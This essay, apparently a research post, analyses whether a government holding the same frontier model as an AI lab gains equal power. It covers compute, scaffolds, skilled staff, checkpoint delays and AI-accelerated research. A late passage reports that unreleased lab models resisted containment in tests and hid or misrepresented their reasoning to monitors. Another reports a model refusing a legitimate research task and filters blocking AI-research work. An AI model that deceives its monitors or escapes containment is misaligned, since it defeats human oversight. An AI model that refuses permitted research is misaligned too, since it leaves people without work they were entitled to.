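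Labs do not publish how many copies they can run. If a lab could run a million (an illustrative figure) and *a* were 0.5, it would produce about 11 times as much as a government with 8,000 copies and about three times as much as one with 90,000. The $9 billion would then make a difference on tasks that reward quantity, but $168 is enough for a task like Zero Energy.

### Threshold tasks and competitive tasks

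Breaking into Zero Energy was a threshold task, which a party completes by reaching a fixed level of ability and spending, whatever a rival spends. Success on a competitive task depends on doing more or better work than a rival. Premise 3 of the argument for equality, that the same model gives both sides the same capacity, is nearly true for threshold tasks that both sides can afford, but false for competitive tasks unless both sides also have similar numbers of copies.

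Some tasks are still too hard for today's models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though the institute thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, includes challenges in which models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of those rated "Hard", up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated "Elite". If the models have no chance of solving the Elite challenges, a lab and a government with the same model will both fail, however many chips they have. If there is a tiny chance, the side that can run thousands of attempts will probably succeed first.

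A low compute threshold helps a lab insider as much as it helps a government. A task that costs a few hundred dollars in compute is easy to hide inside a company that runs its models all day. A rule that limited or tracked only very large uses of inference compute wouldn't cover it. Detailed logs of what each copy did would be more likely to reveal it.

The same activity can be a threshold task in one situation and a competitive task in another. Zero Energy had no defenders, so nobody made the break-in harder while the model worked. On a live network, the defender could search for the same flaws, close them, and watch for intruders. The attacker would then have to look for flaws the defender had missed, and the result would depend partly on how thoroughly each side had searched.

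A government could probably afford a good first search. Running GPT-6.2 Astra a dozen times against each of 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would, at the median cost and time, cost about $20 million and occupy about 2,600 copies for a month. That is a small part of what $800 million would buy. Real networks are often larger, and someone would still have to repair the flaws without breaking anything. But a government with the same model could remove many of the cheap ways to break in, even with far fewer chips than the lab. It would remain exposed to an attacker who spent a hundred times as much on one important target.

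Economists often describe contests with a formula from Gordon Tullock, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If output is the measure of effort, a government facing a lab with a tenfold lead would win about 9 percent of the time. Cutting that lead to threefold would raise its chance to about 25 percent, so in this model a government can gain a lot by catching up partway. Real contests over power are more complicated, and often depend on things that running more copies cannot supply.

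Most of the abilities that worried Forethought involve both kinds of task. The table gives rough judgments of what a lab would gain from running a hundred times as many copies of the same model as the government.

| Task | Kind of task | What the lead in copies is likely to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Break into one network that nobody is watching | Threshold | A faster break-in |
| Break into a network whose defenders have the same model | Competitive | A deeper search, and flaws that the defenders missed |
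| Advise a leader on one decision | Mostly threshold | Little, because the leader can read only so much advice |
| Win over voters against an organised opponent | Competitive | More messages and more testing of them, although voters have limited attention |
| Copy a known weapon design | Threshold | Speed, if materials and factories are not the bottleneck |
| Invent better weapons or better AI | Competitive | More ideas and more attempts, within the limits of what the lab can test |

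The number of copies probably matters most in open-ended research, because the work is never finished. A lab with more copies can explore more ideas at once, reason for longer about the best ones, and check more of the results. It can also use those copies to help build its next model. But many ideas need experiments, which take time and use chips that could otherwise run more copies. Someone also has to choose the questions and recognise a good answer, so extra copies may produce little in an office without people who can do both.

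## Skilled staff and in-house tools: why the same model performs differently in different hands

A lab and a government with the same model get equally good work from each copy only if they are equally skilled at using it. A less skilled government can compensate by using more chips to run more copies. Suppose output is *q* × *N*^*a*, where *q* is the quality of each copy's work and *N* is the number of copies. If the government's *q* is half the lab's, it needs 2^(1/*a*) times as many copies to match the lab's output. That is four times as many when *a* is 0.5, and about ten times as many when *a* is 0.3.

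Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks.

### One task from prompt to result

Several teams have run the same models with different scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation that test how well an AI system learns something unfamiliar. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal moves, but no rules or stated goal. People have solved every game. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many moves it needs compared with a human.

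A language model only reads and writes text, so it can't play the game by itself. The scaffold turns the grid into text, adds instructions, and sends both to the model. The model writes out private reasoning and names a move. The scaffold then makes that move in the game and sends back the new grid. A long game can take hundreds of these rounds.

From the second round on, whoever builds the scaffold has to choose how much of the earlier rounds the model sees. ARC Prize's original scaffold showed it the past moves and brief notes, but threw away its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh on every move, because it could see what it had done but not why.

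Whoever runs the model must also decide what to do when the history grows too long for it to read at once. ARC Prize's scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model also lost what it had seen early in the game. The alternative is compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary that the model continues from. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and continue from summaries, and runs them this way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Its engineers had the advantage of knowing how the model was trained, while an outsider might see only that it plays badly.

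With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later tested a similar setup and found larger differences in percentage points.

Government work involves the same kinds of choices. If a tax office wants a model to find security flaws in an old payment system, someone has to decide which code the model reads first, set up a test copy where it can try an attack, record the ideas it has ruled out, and check that the flaws it reports are real. A lab's engineers could give good advice on the model's memory and tools, but they would know nothing about the payment system.

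### From 70 to 100 percent with the same model

ARC Prize now tests models with two scaffolds. The standard one treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses the memory features that the model's maker designed for it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard scaffold and 100 percent with the adapter. ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, lists the 100 percent score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives a fuller comparison for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

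| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

More reasoning did not make up for the cruder scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent at a cost of $23,457 when it used the adapter with reasoning switched off. With the standard scaffold and the highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7 percent and cost $26,098. On the games it solved both ways, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens, so nearly twice as many games could have been run on the same chips. A shortage of chips would therefore limit an agency more if it had a poor scaffold.

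The scaffold can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold with 81.2 percent, according to Faisal. ARC Prize lists it at 97.7 percent overall, presumably with an adapter, but behind GPT-6.2 Astra. A ministry that chose a model by its standard score might pick the wrong one if it planned to use a different scaffold.

ARC Prize kept its standard scaffold minimal to compare companies fairly, so the 30-point gap doesn't measure lab insiders' advantage over everyone else. A competent outsider could close most of it by reading the instructions, because OpenAI tells its customers to use the better settings and ARC Prize has published its testing code. But not everyone does this. OpenAI mentions an earlier public test that produced surprisingly low scores because whoever ran it used a generic scaffold that dropped the model's reasoning.

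Outsiders can also get better results from a model than its maker does. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a scaffold called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, compared with 38.3 percent using OpenAI's two settings. The comparison somewhat overstates Schema's advantage, because the researchers reran the games that went badly with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, and because anyone can study the public games in advance, but these factors probably don't explain a difference of 57 points.

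*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) may be the most relevant case for a government that holds a model's weights. It describes a system that ran an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56 on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The developers removed parts of the model, compressed the rest, retrained it to repair the damage, and rewrote some of the software that runs it. Frieder concludes that the score came from many such choices rather than any single one. A classified network has similar limits, with no internet and too few chips, so a government could probably achieve a lot there, but only with a very good team.

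Labs aren't the only ones with this skill, but they get to practise earlier. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had 10 business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for its pre-release test. A lab's staff may work with a model for months and can improve the scaffold as they go. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra alongside a faster version of the Codex scaffold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the two together finished one set of web-browsing tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol had. Some customers keep up with these releases. The coding agent Devin, for example, was due to get GPT-6 Astra on launch day.

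### Fifty organisations with Mythos

Project Glasswing may resemble a natural experiment on how much staff and tools matter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations so they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. By late May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

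The partners reported very different numbers. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, with a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Both figures appear in HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

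This doesn't mean Cloudflare's staff got seven times as much out of the model, because Cloudflare counted bugs it had found and Mozilla counted vulnerabilities it had patched. They also searched different code, and Firefox may have had fewer easy flaws left after years of public scrutiny. The totals don't show how much computing each used, either. Isolating the effect of staff and tools would require giving two teams the same code and the same budget. Without that comparison, the effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

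Mozilla's results allow a better comparison, because the organisation stayed the same while the model changed. A similar scan of Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4, had found less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities. Mozilla's engineers presumably learned something in the few months between the two scans, and the code was not identical, but most of the increase probably came from the model.

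Staff matter more once the model has found the flaws. Anthropic reported that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than finding them. Techzine quotes the same conclusion, that the bottleneck is "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches". A stronger model adds to the backlog of unpatched flaws, at least until people trust models to write and install patches on their own. A software company can assign the repairs to the engineers who wrote the program. A government agency that bought its software from a contractor may have nobody who understands the code, and has to pay the contractor to fix it.

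### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

Few organisations know more about breaking into networks than the NSA, but it still got help from an AI lab. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. They were helping it use Mythos and customise the model for "specialized applications", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether the engineers took part in active operations or only helped with the setup.

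The most likely explanation is that the NSA knew its targets and how to attack them, Anthropic knew the model, and the work required both. This is only modest evidence that a government can't manage alone, because software companies often place engineers with big customers, and six people is very few for an agency of the NSA's size. The engineers may have spent more time teaching NSA staff to use the model than operating it themselves. The agency's dependence on the lab will be brief if its staff can learn what the engineers know in a few months, but if every new model has to be customised again, the agency will want Anthropic's engineers for as long as it uses Anthropic's models.

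The arrangement also gives the lab some power over its customer. Anthropic's engineers were working inside the NSA even though the Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, had declared the company a supply chain risk in March and was fighting it in court. Anthropic could presumably recall the engineers, and a contract that guarantees access to the model might not prevent that. Engineers who customise a model also learn what the agency wants it for, which makes it harder to meet one of the conditions for equal access, that the lab cannot watch how the government uses the model.

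### Obstacles inside government

The engineers probably had to work on site because the data could not leave. When a commercial customer's scaffold fails, the customer can send the lab a transcript of the run. The NSA can't do that if the transcript describes a foreign network it is trying to enter. Someone who can diagnose the failure has to read the transcript on site, which requires a security clearance.

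That requirement also makes it hard for agencies to hire such people themselves. A clearance can take months and normally requires American citizenship, which rules out many of the foreign researchers at American labs. Agencies also pay far less than labs do. An agency could train its current analysts, who know the data well, but they can't practise on a model until it reaches their network.

An official also has to review the security of new software and formally accept the remaining risk before an agency connects it to a government network. This works reasonably well for a program that changes once a year, but scaffolds change much more often. If every new tool needs another review, the agency will end up running a new model inside an old scaffold. On a classified network, the scaffold also can't look something up online or download a missing program, so a method that works well at the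 lab may fail there until somebody rewrites it.

Old software can also limit what a government gets out of a model. A lab's work suits AI models unusually well because most of it is code that a model can read, change and test within minutes. A government tax office's payment system might run on a mainframe, with paper documentation and no test copy. The model can't do much there until people build a way for it to see the system and try things out safely.

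U.S. Cyber Command, which carries out the military's hacking operations, is preparing in case it loses access to a particular lab's model. It is building infrastructure that lets its operators swap one model for another regardless of vendor or country of origin, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. Its chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, wants this to work even if operators ask for an open model made in China. The command needed years of preparation inside the Pentagon and Congress to get its first dedicated AI funding, which arrived in 2026.

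A system like this makes the command less dependent on any one company, but it may get less out of each model. ARC Prize's standard scaffold also treats all models alike, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower with it than with an adapter. Cyber Command could write an adapter for every model it uses, but it would then need people who know each model well and keep up as it changes.

Former military leaders and people in the industry told Axios that the harder problem was how fast the command could put models to use. Some of the delay is deliberate. Novotny said the command checks that a model follows its operators' instructions, including those on what not to attack, and ruled out running one without human control. These rules are sensible, but a small group of insiders planning to seize power would not follow them.

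Agencies also start learning to use a model at different times, so a government can have a model before the officials who most need to learn it have used it. While the White House was still negotiating access to Mythos Preview, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks, did not.

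### Whether stronger models need less expert users

Skilled staff and in-house tools might matter less with each new model. A strong enough model could build its own scaffold, design its own experiments and explain the results to a novice, so an ordinary official would get nearly as much from it as a lab researcher does.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and measures only the last two. A government would probably have the most trouble buying this kind of skill, since people usually acquire it over years of research.

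It consists of eight tasks from AI research, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second model, Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The first model reads the report and designs the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and last up to 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same budget and also used Opus 4.8 for programming, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

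The compute multiplier compares a model with the best human attempt on each task. If that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human experts. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower bound is above 1, the value that would match the best human attempts. For the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

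This helps a government with few experts. Suppose its researchers need twice as much chip time as the best human attempt, which gives them a multiplier of 0.5. If they let Opus 5.5 design the experiments, their multiplier rises to 2.3, as if their chip had become 4.6 times as fast. A lab that also leaves the design to Opus 5.5 gets the same 2.3, so it loses its advantage in taste.

But a lab can combine the model with its experts, and the study does not measure how well they work together. An expert who steps in when the model goes wrong might do much better than either alone, or might just slow it down. Leading models are also improving more slowly at surpassing an expert's result than at reaching it faster. The quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

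The tasks also came ready-made. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each took about 30 hours to design and implement, and people then tried to break it. Every task has a clear score and gives quick feedback. An official who wants to know whether a country's power grid is safe from hackers has no such score, and an expert would have to work out what to test and what a good result would look like.

When there is no score to aim for, even experienced researchers don't always agree on which project is better. Researchers at Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The right answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those answers 77 percent of the time. A ministry without such researchers would struggle to tell whether a model had chosen good research questions.

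### Refusals that skill can't fix

Jaffe and Sherburn met another obstacle when Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. They treated the refusal as missing data, and leaving the task out barely changed the result. That is fair in a study of ability, but an agency that needed the task done would have got no work from the model.

TasteVal partly supports the prediction in *Model access for third-parties* that elicitation will matter little. Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that their two-model scaffold held the models back compared with an ordinary one, so the choice of scaffold seems to have mattered far less on these tasks than on ARC-AGI-3. Replies to the post describe restrictions on using Fable. One commenter could not get it to discuss an article about whether the human brain is "undertrained". Another reported that Apollo Research had no access to a version without strict filters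 on AI research. Someone who develops tests at METR wrote that always working under those filters "would be pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D".

These reports show that a skilled user with a capable model can still fail to get the work done because the lab's safeguards make the model refuse. They don't refute the author's claim, since the refusals aren't caused by a lack of skill. Labs have programmes that relax the hacking safeguards for approved organisations, but one commenter did not recall any equivalent for AI research. A spy agency can probably negotiate an exemption, but a competition authority or parliamentary committee that wants to examine a lab's research might find it harder.

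For outsiders whose work differs from the lab's own, the author suggests building tests and training tasks and asking the lab to train its models on them. A health ministry could do that, but a spy agency would have to tell the lab what it wanted to be good at and then wait. The agency would be better off if it could train the model itself, and one of the replies is more hopeful that this will be possible. It predicts that labs will build secure fine-tuning services to protect themselves even against an attacker with an employee's access. Labs could then offer those services to outsiders at little extra risk.

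### What gets easier as models improve

Newer models lose less from a crude scaffold. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best verified score was about 0.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July without the memory features, and Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 percent on the standard scaffold by November. The gap between the two scaffolds also narrowed, from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores are capped at 100 percent and the largest possible gap shrinks as the lower score rises.

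Models have also begun to build their own tools. In one of ARC Prize's experiments, GPT-6 Astra could run code in a sandbox, a closed-off computing space. While playing a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. A government that has the model also has this programming skill, so a lab's head start in writing scaffolds should lose value fairly quickly.

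But somebody has to give the model the sandbox, which on a government network means a security review. A real task also needs data from an office that may not want to share it. If the model finds a flaw in the payment system, an official still has to decide whether to risk a repair that could stop people's refunds. Better models may strengthen the case for approval, but someone still has to give it. A lab's executives can connect a new model to the company's code and chips largely on their own authority, while an agency may first need agreement from its security office, its contractors and other departments.

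## Newer checkpoints: how a short delay can become a large gap

The lab keeps training while an agency collects these approvals. Both have the same model on the day of delivery and perhaps for a few weeks afterward. Then the lab's staff move to a newer checkpoint while the agency is still vetting and installing the old one. By the time the agency's analysts log in to the old model, the lab's researchers may have stopped using it.

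Suppose a lab delivers a checkpoint every three months and the agency needs two months to get each one running. The agency is two months behind the lab when a checkpoint goes live, and the gap grows to five months before the next one does, for an average of three and a half months. More frequent deliveries would reduce that average, but never below the two months that installation takes.

*Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will trail labs' best internal ones by three to six months. It expects the delay to grow, mostly because governments will have more say over releases and move slowly, and because stronger models need more vetting. Labs' need for revenue, however, gives them a reason to release sooner. If a government's agencies get a model only on release, slower vetting by that government would also delay its own access.

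The author thinks these delays put outsiders at little disadvantage before the disputes over Mythos in 2026, because each model was only slightly better than the last. The faster models improve, the further behind a delay of the same length leaves outsiders.

### Counting missed doublings

If some measure of ability doubles every *D* months, and one side is *L* months behind, then the leader's score exceeds the follower's by a factor of

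ratio = 2^(*L*/*D*)

The exponent *L*/*D* is the number of doublings by which the follower is behind. With a doubling time of six months, a government three months behind is half a doubling behind, so the ratio is 2^0.5, or about 1.4. With a doubling time of three months, the same delay is one full doubling and the ratio is 2, while a six-month delay makes the ratio 4.

| Doubling time | 1 month behind | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
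|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3.5 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The rows for 7 and 3.5 months correspond to estimates of how quickly METR's "time horizon" doubles. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes about half the time. It was around two hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Delaney and Acharya. According to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's old estimate of the doubling time was seven months and the estimate for more recent models is about three and a half, though the faster trend could be an artefact. If the faster trend is real, an agency with an average delay of three and a half months has, on average, half the lab's time horizon.

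Doubling the pace of progress has the same effect on the ratio as doubling the delay. So if progress speeds up, an agency can fall further behind while still installing models as quickly as it did last year.

### What twice the score is worth

If the lab's model scores twice as high on a benchmark as the government's, the lab's advantage in power could be much smaller or larger than that, depending on whether the work can be split up. Suppose the lab's model can manage 20-hour tasks and the government's can manage 10-hour ones. Officials could often split a 20-hour job in two, check the result at the halfway point, and lose very little. But if the job can't be split because the hard part is considering all of it at once, the older model may be no help at all.

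For threshold tasks, the effect of a delay depends mainly on whether the threshold lies between the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, the British test network, while GPT-6.2 Astra, launched about four months later, did so every time. A government with only the older model would have concluded that the network was safe from AI, at least under the test's conditions. On an easier network that both models could enter, a four-month lead would have saved some time and money. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, though a longer delay makes it more likely that newer models will cross an important threshold in the meantime.

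A newer model also improves the quality of each copy's work, *q* in the earlier formula for output. If a fourfold lead on a benchmark meant a fourfold lead in *q*, a government with the older model would need 16 times as many copies as the lab to match its output when *a* is 0.5. The lead in *q* is probably smaller, since many jobs are well within the older model's ability. But the government may already have fewer chips than the lab, so even a smaller lead would add to its disadvantage.

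### If the doubling time itself shrinks

If the doubling time of AI capability stays constant, a government that gets each model three months late trails the lab by the same ratio every year. Many forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink as AI takes over more of AI research. Progress would then be faster than exponential, and the same three-month delay would leave the government behind by a larger ratio each year.

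*Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with numbers from the AI Futures model, which forecasts how AI might automate AI research. The post lists the uplift in software research and development, meaning how much faster that work goes with AI than without it, from the newest AI model and from models three and six months older. Dividing the newest model's uplift by each older model's uplift gives the lab's lead.

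| Forecast date and milestone | Uplift from newest model | From a model 3 months older | From a model 6 months older | Lead over 3-month delay | Lead over 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, automated coder | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2029, AI that beats top experts | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 25 |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 | 189 |

In the first row, a three-month delay produces the same lead as it would if uplift doubled steadily every six months. Eleven months later, the same delay produces a 20-fold lead. Solving the delay formula for the doubling time gives about six months before June 2028 and about three weeks just before May 2029. An agency that needed two months to install a model at that later rate would miss nearly three doublings.

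These forecasts are shaky. The author put question marks beside the two delayed figures for June 2028, and also thinks the table overstates the gap for outsiders, because they will mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software research. The same is true of most government work, so a lead of 189 in software research would not make a lab 189 times as good at winning a court case. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a related forecast of AI progress, carries a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

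### The pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides better evidence on the current pace. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

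The main publishable evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

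An outsider who tracked only released models could have missed the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that those models' scores are consistent with Mythos being a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, but that the scores of internal models rule this out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Mowshowitz also mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. A government that planned its installation schedule around the public record would have underestimated the lab's pace.

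Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers have to take much of the case on trust. METR does not accept payment for its work but uses access and free tokens that labs provide, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's staff saw the redacted material and still called their estimate very uncertain.

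METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve, not how many months they are ahead of the government's. But a government can use that pace to estimate how far behind a delay leaves it. If a useful measure used to double every six months and now doubles every three, a lab three months ahead of an agency used to lead by a factor of about 1.4 and now leads by a factor of 2.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires a year of progress that would have taken two years at the earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. The policy lets the company count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic relied on an expected one, citing future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had seen from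 current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the filing doesn't identify those future models or give a date or size for the acceleration.

The company may also have been slow to notice its own progress. In August, it had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Benchmarks measure finished models,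 so the research behind those models is already months old. A government would find it even harder to notice an acceleration in time, because it would need the lab's forecasts as well as its test results, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models.

### Models that may never leave the lab

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use or stop training them.

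Some of these abilities had already become public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. These results show that the labs' internal models were ahead of the ones they had released. The report doesn't include the length of that lead in months or whether any government had the models.

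If a lab stopped releasing its best models, the delay *L* in the formula would grow by one month every month for a government that relied on releases. After a year, the ratio would be 4 with a doubling time of six months and 16 with a doubling time of three months. The preview in the June 2026 order would not cover the withheld models either.

But a lab may not be able to fully use a model it can't control. Sources told Mills that the strongest internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Insiders who planned to misuse such a model would have to worry that it was deceiving them too. An older model that its users understand might be more useful for some purposes. A government that insisted on the newest checkpoint would take on the same risk as the lab.

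### How a lab's use of a model helps to build the next one

A lab can use its current model to help build the next one, by having it write training code, produce training data, help design experiments and look for faults in training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of later versions of Codex. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, before outsiders could buy it. On average, they estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive.

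In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted parts. Models get stronger through more computing power for training and better methods for using it. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so research on methods has to go three times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times.

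Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, with the pace of research proportional to √(labour × chips), then doubling the pace with the same chips takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, though substantially more or less would be plausible. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. People are poor judges of their own speed, and the earlier figure of four may have measured something slightly different, but a rise from four to twelve within a year would be consistent with this account.

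If research on methods really is going two to three times as fast, Anthropic has roughly reached the uplift of 2.8 that the AI Futures table gives for June 2028. That would be about a year and a half early. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, so this is weak evidence that the table's other forecasts will also come true early.

The loop may be weaker than these estimates imply. METR itself attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but believes that other causes contributed more in late 2025. A lab can also produce far more code without making far more progress. Kwa, a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, analysed the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on that other work and AI speeds up only the coding, even instant code can at most double what they finish. Any larger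 gain depends on AI taking over the other work too, such as choosing experiments, where TasteVal found Opus 5.5 ahead of the best human attempts.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark gives at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human help. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he knows the work well but also has a stake in it. If he is right, the people who run the lab will still decide what the successor is for, but they will need few other people to build it.

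A government that does not train models does not get a better model by using one. If a tax office spends a month using a model to repair its payment system, it ends up with a better payment system and the same model. A lab that spends the month on research may end up with a better model, which it can use for the next month's research. The tax office's fees help pay for that research. An agency with the weights could improve its copy somewhat by training it on its own records, but it would have to repeat much of that work on each new checkpoint or stay with the old one.

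If the lab delivers new models regularly, the government eventually receives the better model, but it has no influence over how fast the next one comes or what that model is good at. For example, the government may want a model that understands old mainframes, while the lab's next model is mainly better at AI research.

### What would shrink the gap

Regulation, a chip shortage or an agreed pause could slow the labs, which would lengthen the doubling time and shrink the gap that a given delay creates. A six-month pause in training would let the agency that needs two months for installation catch up completely. A rule that slowed only the release of models would widen the gap for agencies that wait for release, because labs would keep training and using models internally in the meantime. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. The effect on the gap depends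 on whether the company also slows its training and internal use.

Labs have given mixed signals about slowing down voluntarily. Chan and Huamani reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. A spokesperson later told Mills that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that Anthropic won't slow frontier development alone, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. The one security delay doesn't outweigh that plan, so a government would be unwise to count on one company's restraint while its competitors continue.

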